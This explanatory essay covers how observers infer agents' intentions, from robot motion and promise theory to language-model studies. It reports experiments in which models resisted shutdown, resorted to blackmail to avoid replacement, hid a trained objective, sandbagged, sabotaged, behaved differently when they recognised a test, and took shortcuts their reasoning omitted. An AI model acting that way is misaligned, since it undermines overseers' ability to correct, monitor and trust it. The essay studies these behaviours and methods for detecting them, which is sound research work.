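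Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs even when told to allow it with the task unfinished. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the models' behaviour was too sensitive to wording for this environment to reveal much about self-preservation, although a mild preference for self-preservation remained possible.

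In reply to a commenter, Palisade's researchers wrote that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and that they mostly didn't find it convincing. They had tested it by warning models that after a shutdown "you will never run again", which substantially increased resistance in every model tested. But they thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction because it was so unrealistic. Another commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that rewarded the model for shutting down when notified. Adding a similar warning to those instructions made no appreciable difference to o4-mini and codex-mini. This commenter suspected that the models were acting as they had in training, where an automatic grader rewards finished tasks.

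Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what counts as self-preservation. One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Explicit instructions might override that reasoning in one case without removing it. A reply distinguished a goal that a user gives a model and can limit from a goal that the model carries from one situation to another. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths intends to prevent the shutdown, but as a means. The experiments are evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake, and they support the critic's point that a model can resist shutdown without such a wish.

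*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later, larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent after the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, and fell to 2 per cent only when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Ambiguity therefore explains the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5 much better than that of Grok 4.

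Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. The models were doing harmless maths, all the results came from one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4. These are equally good reasons not to generalise from the resistance or from the compliance. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a language model controlling a physical robot had resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

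Other experiments have removed the unfinished task. A commenter objecting to Rajamanoharan and Nanda cited a test by Anthropic in which models learned that a system with the same goals would replace them. Most still resorted to blackmail, even when they had no assigned goal. In some of their reasoning, the models appealed to self-preservation, but in some they expressed distrust of the executive or of the claim that the replacement had the same goals. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

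A role-swapping test comes closer to isolating a model's self-interest. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether to replace one piece of software with another, once as the software already in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model that invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second is favouring itself. A general dislike of upgrades would make it oppose switching in both roles.

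In a study reported by Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that models may also try to keep other models running. They suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either motive could contribute to resistance in other tests, even without any wish for self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests a model that chooses whether to keep running or stop. It counts a choice to keep running as shutdown avoidance, but does not treat it as proof of a motive.

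### Agents that make their goals easy to read

So far the agent has acted without regard to what the observer will conclude, but a robot that works alongside people may need to consider what they will infer from its movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

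Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the example of a robot reaching for a green object with a red one beside it. A straight reach is the most predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either object. If the hand curves away from the red object, the movement is less efficient but the goal is clear much sooner.

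To plan a legible movement, the robot runs the observer's calculation on itself. At each point on a possible path, it works out what probability an observer who expects efficient movement would give to each goal. It then scores the path by

legibility = [sum of P(true goal | path so far) × (T − t)] / [sum of (T − t)]

where t is the time so far and T is the total time. The factor T − t gives more weight to early moments. Suppose an observer looks at a robot bound for the dock at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On a direct route, the observer's probability for the dock might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.58. On a route that swings away from the charger, it might be 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99, for a score of 0.82.

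A robot can exaggerate its movements too much. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports studies in which curved movements made the robot's goal clearer to untrained users, but only up to a point. Past that point, people became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. A very wide swing away from the charger may suggest that the robot is going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

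Persiani and Hellström apply the idea to whole plans. Their program generates up to 200 plans for the same goal and picks the one that makes the goal clearest, with an optional penalty for length. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot takes a harder route over obstacles because the easiest route would seem to lead to other rooms. To choose well, the robot needs a model of how the commander thinks it plans. For instance, the commander will not take the obstacles into account, because the map does not show them.

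Plans that make the goal clearer are usually longer. In a parcel-delivery problem, the clearest plans were about three times as legible as the shortest ones by the program's measure, and about three times as long. With a small penalty for length, the plans were 43 per cent more legible than the shortest and 17 per cent longer. In block stacking, the clearest plans were six times as long as the shortest, partly because the program could repeat some actions just to signal its goal. In one test problem, no plan was clearer than the shortest when the observer could see everything.

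### Decoys and mimics

An agent that can predict an observer's conclusions can also mislead the observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that should inform some observers but not others. The paper uses two strategies that earlier researchers called "showing the false", where the robot moves as if towards a decoy, and "hiding the true", where it keeps several goals about equally plausible.

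Hiding the true goal keeps the likelihood ratio near 1, so the observer remains uncertain. A decoy makes the evidence favour the wrong goal, and an observer who assumes that the robot is taking an efficient route becomes more confident in that goal with every step. Yammanuru and colleagues found that staying in an unfriendly observer's view can mislead them more than staying out of it, so seeing more of a path does not always help the observer.

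An observer who suspects deception can add it to the list of hypotheses. Suppose the robot is going to the dock or the charger, with probability 0.50 each, and one in ten charger-bound robots at first behaves exactly like a dock-bound one. Enough steps towards the dock will rule out the ordinary charger-bound robots, and the probability of the dock then settles at 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Further steps cannot raise it until the paths diverge, because a pretending robot is just as likely to take them as one that is really going to the dock (a likelihood ratio of 1).

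The harmless insect in Burgess's question that looks poisonous presents the same problem, though it has no plan to deceive. If a fifth of the insects with a certain pattern are harmless, the chance that a bird has found a harmless one is still one in five however long it looks at the pattern. Tasting the insect would settle the matter but could poison the bird. *Promise Theory* counts camouflage as a deception, and an observer can say that the insect's markings deceive birds without attributing an aim to the insect. Evolution could have produced the markings because they deterred birds.

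### Models that recognise a test

An experimenter who designs a test assumes that the agent responds to the situation set up for it, but a language model may respond instead to being tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the reasoning it had written just after the shutdown notice, and people checked a sample of the classifications. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge. When Gemini had been instructed in advance to allow shutdown, the share rose to 89 per cent.

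Although the share of non-compliant runs with this suspicion rose, their number fell from about 310 to 140 in every 1,000 runs, because the advance instruction cut non-compliant runs from about 930 to 160. The figures leave out the runs in which Gemini complied, so they do not show whether suspicion became more common overall. If Gemini was just as suspicious in those runs, suspicion would not explain why it sometimes failed to comply.

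Recognising a test can make a model look either worse or better than it would be in ordinary use. Gemini sometimes treated getting round the shutdown as the puzzle it was supposed to solve, which made it look more resistant. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* notes that models in Anthropic's experiments showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real, so tests that models recognised would have understated the problem. An observer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by always adjusting the results in the same direction.

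If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy model never misbehaves, while an untrustworthy one misbehaves in half of the runs it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If the untrustworthy model never recognises a test, each clean run (one without misbehaviour) doubles the odds that the model is trustworthy, and seven clean runs multiply them by 128. If it recognises nine tests in ten, even the untrustworthy model has a 0.95 probability of a clean run. Each clean run then multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, and it takes about 90 to multiply them by 99. If it recognises every test, clean runs don't change the odds.

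Those 90 runs must also give the model independent chances to be fooled. Suppose instead that they all repeat one scenario, that there is a 90 per cent chance this scenario is recognisable as a test, and that an untrustworthy model would then recognise it every time. However many times the scenario was repeated, the odds in favour of trustworthiness could rise by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The observer would learn much more from varied scenarios, or from records of ordinary use in which the model had no reason to suspect a test.

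It is also hard to find out how often a model recognises a test. Both the Gemini figures and Anthropic's comparison relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, so both would miss any case where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

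## Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can look inside an agent may be able to read some of its hidden variables directly. Suppose the warehouse robot has again taken three steps towards the charger, which leaves a probability of 0.59 that it wants the dock. An engineer then reads the robot's map. If the map shows the dock as open, the robot had no mistaken reason to avoid it, and the probability that it wants the dock falls to 0.24. If the map shows the dock as closed, the probability returns to its prior of 0.80, because a robot with that belief would have headed for the charger whatever it wanted.

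The map determines how much the three steps count as evidence of the goal, though it does not reveal the goal itself. An unreliable reading of the map helps less. If the engineer misreads one map in five, the two probabilities become 0.40 and 0.73.

An observer with access to agents' internal states can also tell apart agents that have behaved identically. The medical AI with world model P treated its usual patients exactly as the one with model Q did, but an observer who could read both models would know which AI was going to switch treatments.

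A language model represents each token as a list of unlabelled numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, uses 2,880 numbers per token at each layer. An engineer cannot simply display these as a map, so researchers have to work out what information they contain.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that recovers a fact from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the fact, record the activations, and train the probe to predict the fact from those activations. They then test it on new inputs. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about the fact.

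The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe passes the activations through a small network of its own. It can find information stored in a more complicated form, but it can also compute part of the answer itself. For example, a picture from the robot's camera may contain everything needed to plan a route to the dock, and a powerful enough probe could learn to compute that route from the picture even if the robot never plans routes.

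A probe also tests only for what its makers chose. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a linear probe can help establish whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what the objective is.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to test whether a model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of 300 grids and told it to reach a goal square on each in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like. The maps showed the whole grid because language models did badly when part of it was hidden, and even GPT-5.1 walked into known dead ends.

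Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves in this setting were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would take that route about half the time.

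An observer might conclude that the model wanted the key as well as the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress the association when keys were irrelevant to the task. Pursuing the key would then be something between a second goal and a habit. The prompt also explained at some length how keys open doors, which may have drawn the model's attention to them. The probes provide no evidence on this question, because the researchers did not train them to recognise keys.

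The probes were trained on the grids without keys. Each probe received the activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, together with the coordinates of one square, and classified that square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Classifying every square in turn produced a decoded map. The nonlinear probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares and the linear one about 39 per cent, so whatever information the model stored about the grid was not in a simple form.

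The decoded maps nearly always marked the true position of the goal, but they often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too, and they marked walls unreliably. The most probable square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

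| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of truly wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9 per cent, ranging from 88 per cent on fairly open grids to 37 per cent in the densest mazes. It bears on intent in the same way as the robot's map. If a move away from the goal would have been right on the grid as the model represented it, the model may have been trying to reach the goal with mistaken beliefs about the grid, rather than not trying to reach it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations account for a substantial share of the failures. Some of the moves must fit the represented grid by luck, since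 on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

The rest of the table gives a reason for caution, because at every size the model's moves fitted the true grid at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map. Judging from the figures, about 8 of every 100 moves were right only on the decoded map and about 13 only on the true grid. If the model were steering by the decoded map, the first number should be much larger than the second. On the largest grids the two were about equal.

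The researchers think choosing one square for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions instead, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did. This result is suggestive, but a longer list of candidates makes almost any move easier to explain, just as an observer can explain any path by adding enough stops to it.

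The information a probe recovers also depends on when it is applied. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of a different probe, which predicted the model's next ten moves, rose from 42 to 66 per cent on the first move. The model seems to represent the grid roughly until it has decided what to do, and after that to represent mostly its decision.

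Arghal and colleagues took two precautions against this second probe solving the maze itself. They made it predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not build a plausible route step by step, and they tested it in three sizes. A probe that solved the maze itself should have improved with size, but the middle size did best overall.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can detect information that does not affect the agent's decisions. Researchers test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second output becomes more like the first.

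Arghal and colleagues paired 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that each had a different right move. They copied the model's activations on one grid into its run on the other, one layer at a time, trying three layers and four places in the text. The model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it, but that replaces so much of the model's internal state that it comes close to giving the model the other grid.

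These results do not prove that the model did not use the map. The researchers think their intervention may have failed because the same information exists at many layers, and the untouched layers make up for the one they changed. But they had decoded their maps from one of those three layers, so they have no direct evidence that the model used the map they decoded. They describe the causal link as an open challenge.

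A model can use a representation of an outcome without intending that outcome. A robot has to represent where the dock is whether it seeks the dock or avoids it. GPT-OSS-20B would also have needed to represent the goal square if its task had been to describe the grid. Evidence of an intention would have to connect the represented outcome to the choice of action, preferably before the agent acts.

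An experiment with poetry comes closer to this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They read its activations at the end of that line with a natural language autoencoder, made of two modified copies of the model. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Unlike a probe, the method does not need a question chosen in advance.

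The description suggested that Claude was planning to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. When the change was strong enough, Claude no longer ended on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines. Still, the researchers had found a representation of the ending before Claude wrote it, and changing that representation could change the ending. The representation also resembles an intention as Bratman describes it, because Claude had settled on an ending and left the words before it for later.

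Such descriptions can be wrong. The one for the couplet also mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the text's general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why the errors persist. Training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from others, which it can do without being true in every detail. In the paper's tests, the correct description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself with one or more claims falsified, it won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The false claim could be about the model's goal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language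 Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by drawing on several layers and positions, among other changes, but found that extended training can make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of investigation.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows the true goals of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to check whether a method for finding them works. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by training a goal into a model themselves. In their auditing game, one group trains a model to have a known flaw, and other groups try to discover it without being told what it is.

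The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers trained it to exploit a flawed reward model (the program that scores a language model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes some of the dozens of odd habits that resulted, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, an auditor had to identify the single motive behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

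Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that could play many times, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that read its activations. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate how well the investigator would do elsewhere, since Anthropic developed it using the same game.

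Anthropic explains that the successful tools for reading activations worked by helping the auditor trace strange behaviour back to the training data that caused it. A company can do this with its own model, but someone watching a stranger's agent will not have its training data. Without that data, an investigator using natural language autoencoders found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for one using other tools. This suggests that the autoencoders' descriptions carried some information about the motive itself.

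Testing one model with one secret is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

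The best additional tool used only the models' output, not their internals. A second AI wrote the openings of many varied documents, the model under investigation continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, so the tool may have worked partly by getting them to reproduce that material.

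Tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One reason is that it did not always understand what it had found. For example, when a model secretly wrote code that only appeared to pass its tests, one tool detected features related to programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

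Internal evidence therefore does not ensure that the agent's actual goal is on the list of candidates. Many of the 14 behaviours are also more like habits than objectives, so an investigator could succeed by describing what a model does without knowing why.

Other audits give mixed results. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an AI investigator identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and hiding makes the task much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately underperformed. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, conversation and other outside access were not enough to identify them. Several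 methods that read activations looked promising, but only once the auditors knew which models were underperforming, which is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked beforehand.

### Written reasoning as a partial view

An observer can read a language model's written reasoning without special tools, and often find beliefs and aims there that the final answer leaves out. But the model generates this reasoning the same way it generates its other text, and the reasoning may omit something that affects the model's decision.

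An agent's stated reasoning can omit its suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of the descriptions from its natural language autoencoder showed signs of this suspicion, although Claude never mentioned it in its reasoning. The signs also appeared on 26 per cent of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but less than 1 per cent of the time in real conversations.

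There is no independent record of what Claude suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of suspicion appeared where they should. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic made these signs less common, as expected. That supports the method, but the part that writes the descriptions is itself a copy of Claude, and it might infer from the activations that a scenario looks artificial even if the original Claude had not. Probes raise the same concern to a lesser degree, because a probe can also work out an answer itself.

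Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to such cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

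Cheating had probably increased, but an observer who counted mentions would have thought it had fallen by more than half. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut also became much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Suppose a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one. At the start of the run, such reasoning was then about 9 times (1/0.112) as likely from a model that had taken no shortcut as from one that had. By the end, it was about 2.7 times (1/0.364) as likely. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model had taken a shortcut, given that its reasoning didn't mention one, rose from 10 to 27 per cent.

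An explicit mention of a shortcut remains strong evidence, since a model has little reason to invent one. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

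## How an inferred intention differs from a promise

The robot could save the observer most of this work by announcing where it is going. Unlike a model's written reasoning, an announcement is addressed to someone who may rely on it. In Promise Theory, this announcement is a promise, meaning a declared intention that may turn out to be false. An observer could infer the same content, "this robot is going to the dock", by watching for a while, but the inference would still differ from the promise in several ways.

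| | Inferred intention | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the content | The observer | The agent |
| When it is available | After some behaviour | Before any behaviour |
| Situations not yet seen | Whatever the observer's model predicts | Whatever the wording covers |
| Who may revise it | The observer | The agent, perhaps only with the other party's consent |
| What failure means | A wrong prediction | A broken promise |

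*Promise Theory* calls a promise exact if it leaves no room for choice, and inexact otherwise. "I am going to dock 3" is exact about the destination, but "I am going to the east side" might cover both a dock and a charger. The words also need to mean the same thing to speaker and listener. Burgess points out that each agent has its own internal language and no authority makes these languages agree. In a building with two docks, a robot that announces "the dock" could mislead a listener without meaning to.

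Promises are most useful to newcomers. Bergstra and Burgess write that a promise tells people what to expect before they have had time to learn from experience. A new forklift driver can read the robot's timetable on the first morning, but would need weeks to work it out by watching. Repetition also matters less for a promise than for an inferred intention, which usually depends on repeated behaviour. In Bergstra and Burgess's notation, making the same promise twice is the same as making it once, although hearing it again may strengthen the listener's belief.

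A promise can also cover situations that have never arisen, such as "I will go to the dock even if the main aisle is closed". An observer who has only seen the aisle open has to guess what the robot would do if it were closed. The medical AIs with world models P and Q treated their usual patients identically, but a truthful statement of what each would do after the second drug would have told them apart. Bergstra and Burgess say that people "take things for granted" when they use unpromised behaviour without considering whether it will last. A driver who parks in a gap that the robot has always avoided is doing this.

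Conditions can make a promise much less informative. Burgess does not count "I will go to the dock if the aisle is open" as a complete promise until the robot also promises something about the aisle. If another agent owns the aisle, the robot needs that agent's promise to keep the aisle open, and must declare that it is relying on that promise.

### Does the other party have a claim?

If the robot goes to the charger, an observer who had inferred that it was going to the dock made a mistake, but the robot did nothing wrong. If the robot had announced that it was going to the dock, it would have broken a promise. Promise Theory and moral philosophy differ on how much a promise adds.

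Bergstra and Burgess treat promises mainly as a way to share information and manage expectations. They separate promises from obligations for several reasons. Some promises concern the past, such as "I promise that I fed your cat", and leave nothing to do. Obligations also come from many outside sources and can conflict in ways the obliged agent cannot resolve, whereas an agent that makes two incompatible promises has all the information it needs to resolve the conflict.

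Burgess goes further, arguing in his Downstream Principle that the agent receiving a promise has the final power over the outcome. If the provider fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", because it could have arranged an alternative. He applies this to chatbots too, saying it does not help to blame one for a bad answer. On this view, relying on a broken promise is much like relying on a wrong prediction. Burgess recognises moral responsibility, but regards it as a human judgement that only norms or laws can formalise.

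Most moral philosophers think a promise gives the promisee a claim on the promiser. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases this claim on assurance. Suppose Alice deliberately leads Bob to expect she will drive him to the airport. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she means to make him sure, and both understand all this. Scanlon holds that Alice must then drive him unless she has a special justification or Bob releases her. She cannot revise the promise alone, which is a major difference from Promise Theory.

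Predictable behaviour alone does not give others a claim that it continue, as a promise would. According to a well-known story, people in Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. They could not have complained if he had stayed at home. But Scanlon thinks that people have weaker duties about expectations they create without promising. If Kant had knowingly encouraged a neighbour to rely on his walk, and the neighbour stood to lose a lot, he should at least have warned the neighbour before staying at home.

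Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected in 2003 that Scanlon's account seems circular. Bob can be sure of his lift only if he thinks Alice is obliged to give it, but on this account she is obliged only because she has made him sure. Other philosophers, including David Owens, argue that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promiser does, whether or not the promisee expects the promiser to keep it. That fits the case of a friend who is always late and promises to be on time. Nobody believes the promise, but the friend still seems obliged to keep it, which is hard to explain if promises are only information.

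### Contracts inferred from conduct

The law sometimes treats an inferred promise as a real one. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, says that courts may infer a promise wholly or partly from conduct. In the English case *Brogden v Metropolitan Railway Company* (1877), a coal supplier returned a draft contract with some changes, and the railway's agent put it in a drawer. Neither side completed the formalities, but for about two years they traded on the draft's terms. When a dispute arose, the House of Lords held that their conduct had made a contract.

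Even silence can be grounds for inferring a promise. In *Day v Caton*, an 1876 Massachusetts case, a man built a wall partly on his neighbour's land, expecting the neighbour to pay half. The court held that a jury could infer a promise to pay if the neighbour knew of this expectation and watched the work without objecting.

These cases do not make every correct inference a promise. Under the *Restatement*, conduct counts as agreement only if the person intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer agreement from it. What the agent knew about the observer's inference therefore matters, as well as whether that inference was reasonable. Someone who secretly watched the robot's owner send it to the dock every day for a year could not claim that the owner had agreed to keep doing so.

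Courts also sometimes require payment that nobody promised, as when a doctor treats an unconscious stranger. Lawyers call this a contract implied in law, but the duty to pay does not depend on anyone's intention.

Bergstra and Burgess also allow for agreement by conduct. They define a contract as a bundle of proposed promises that takes effect when all the parties accept it. They presume that when an insurance company writes a contract on its own letterhead and the customer signs it, the letterhead counts as the company's signature.

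### How much an announcement is worth

A promise is evidence of what the agent intends, whether or not it creates an obligation. Suppose an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to be heading for the dock or the charger. Robots bound for the dock announce "dock" with probability 0.9, and robots bound for the charger do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the announcement raises the probability that the robot is heading for the dock from 0.5 to 0.9 before it has moved.

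The robot then steps towards the charger. As before, each such step multiplies the odds of the dock by 3/7.

| Steps towards the charger | P(dock) after the announcement | P(dock) without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

After three steps toward the charger, the observer thinks the charger is more likely, but with much less confidence than if the robot had said nothing. The announcement provides ln 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence for the dock, and each step provides 0.847 nats, so the robot must take three steps toward the charger to outweigh the announcement. Because a robot bound for the dock often steps the wrong way, it would need six or seven steps on average to provide as much evidence as the announcement.

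This calculation assumes that robots with the same destination move in the same way whether or not they have announced it. If a lying robot takes a few steps towards the dock to support its story, the observer should not treat those steps as separate evidence.

Burgess's version of Bayes' rule, with a promise π in place of the hypothesis, works in the opposite direction, from an event e to the promise:

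P(π | e) = P(e | π) × P(π) / P(e)

Burgess stresses that all these probabilities are the observer's own assessments. Suppose a bystander thinks that 40 per cent of robots have promised the dispatcher to go to the dock, that those robots arrive 95 per cent of the time, and that the others arrive half the time. The overall probability of an arrival, P(e), is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.68. Seeing a robot arrive at the dock raises the bystander's probability that it made the promise from 0.40 to only 0.56.

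### Honest and dishonest agents

In the bystander's example, a promise made arrival at the dock more likely. Burgess uses this as a test of honesty. For an honest agent,

P(keeping behaviour | promise) ≥ P(keeping behaviour | no promise)

For a dishonest agent, the inequality is reversed. Suppose robots that have promised to go to the dock arrive there only 20 per cent of the time, and robots that have not promised arrive 50 per cent of the time. Seeing a robot arrive then lowers the probability that it made the promise from 0.40 to 0.21.

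A consistently dishonest agent can be as informative as an honest one. If robots bound for the charger announced "dock" 90 per cent of the time and robots bound for the dock did so 10 per cent of the time, an observer who knew this could reverse each announcement. If both groups announced "dock" equally often, the promise would give the observer no information about the behaviour.

The observer usually does not know whether an agent is honest. Suppose 80 per cent of robots are honest, with the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 20 per cent are dishonest, with those probabilities reversed. A robot announces the dock and takes three steps towards the charger. Summing over the four combinations of honesty and destination gives a probability of 0.18 that it is going to the dock. The probability that it is dishonest rises from 0.20 to 0.57, so the observer should give the robot's next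 announcement less weight.

Bergstra and Burgess similarly define trust as an agent's expectation that another will keep a promise, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They also describe a harsher policy, "damnation", under which an agent stops trusting another after one failure. They consider this excessive because the failure may have been outside the other agent's control.

The same problem affects Burgess's inequalities. Suppose a robot announces that it is going to the dock only when the route is crowded and people need to know. It reaches the dock on 70 per cent of its announced trips and on 95 per cent of its unannounced trips, when the route is quiet. By the inequality, the robot counts as dishonest, even though it tried to reach the dock every time. A fair test would compare announced and unannounced trips in similar traffic.

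*Promise Theory* defines deception as a declared intention combined with an incompatible one that the agent keeps hidden. Burgess also suggests that a promise may count as a lie if it produces no events to fulfil it. That seems too broad, since a robot that failed to keep a promise because of a flat battery would then have lied.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

So far we have taken the announcement's reliability as given. Economists try to explain it by asking what the speaker gains from being believed. They call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey more information when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. A robot and a forklift driver who both want to avoid a collision have good reason to exchange honest messages. If the robot only wants the driver to clear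 the lane, it will say whatever gets the driver to move.

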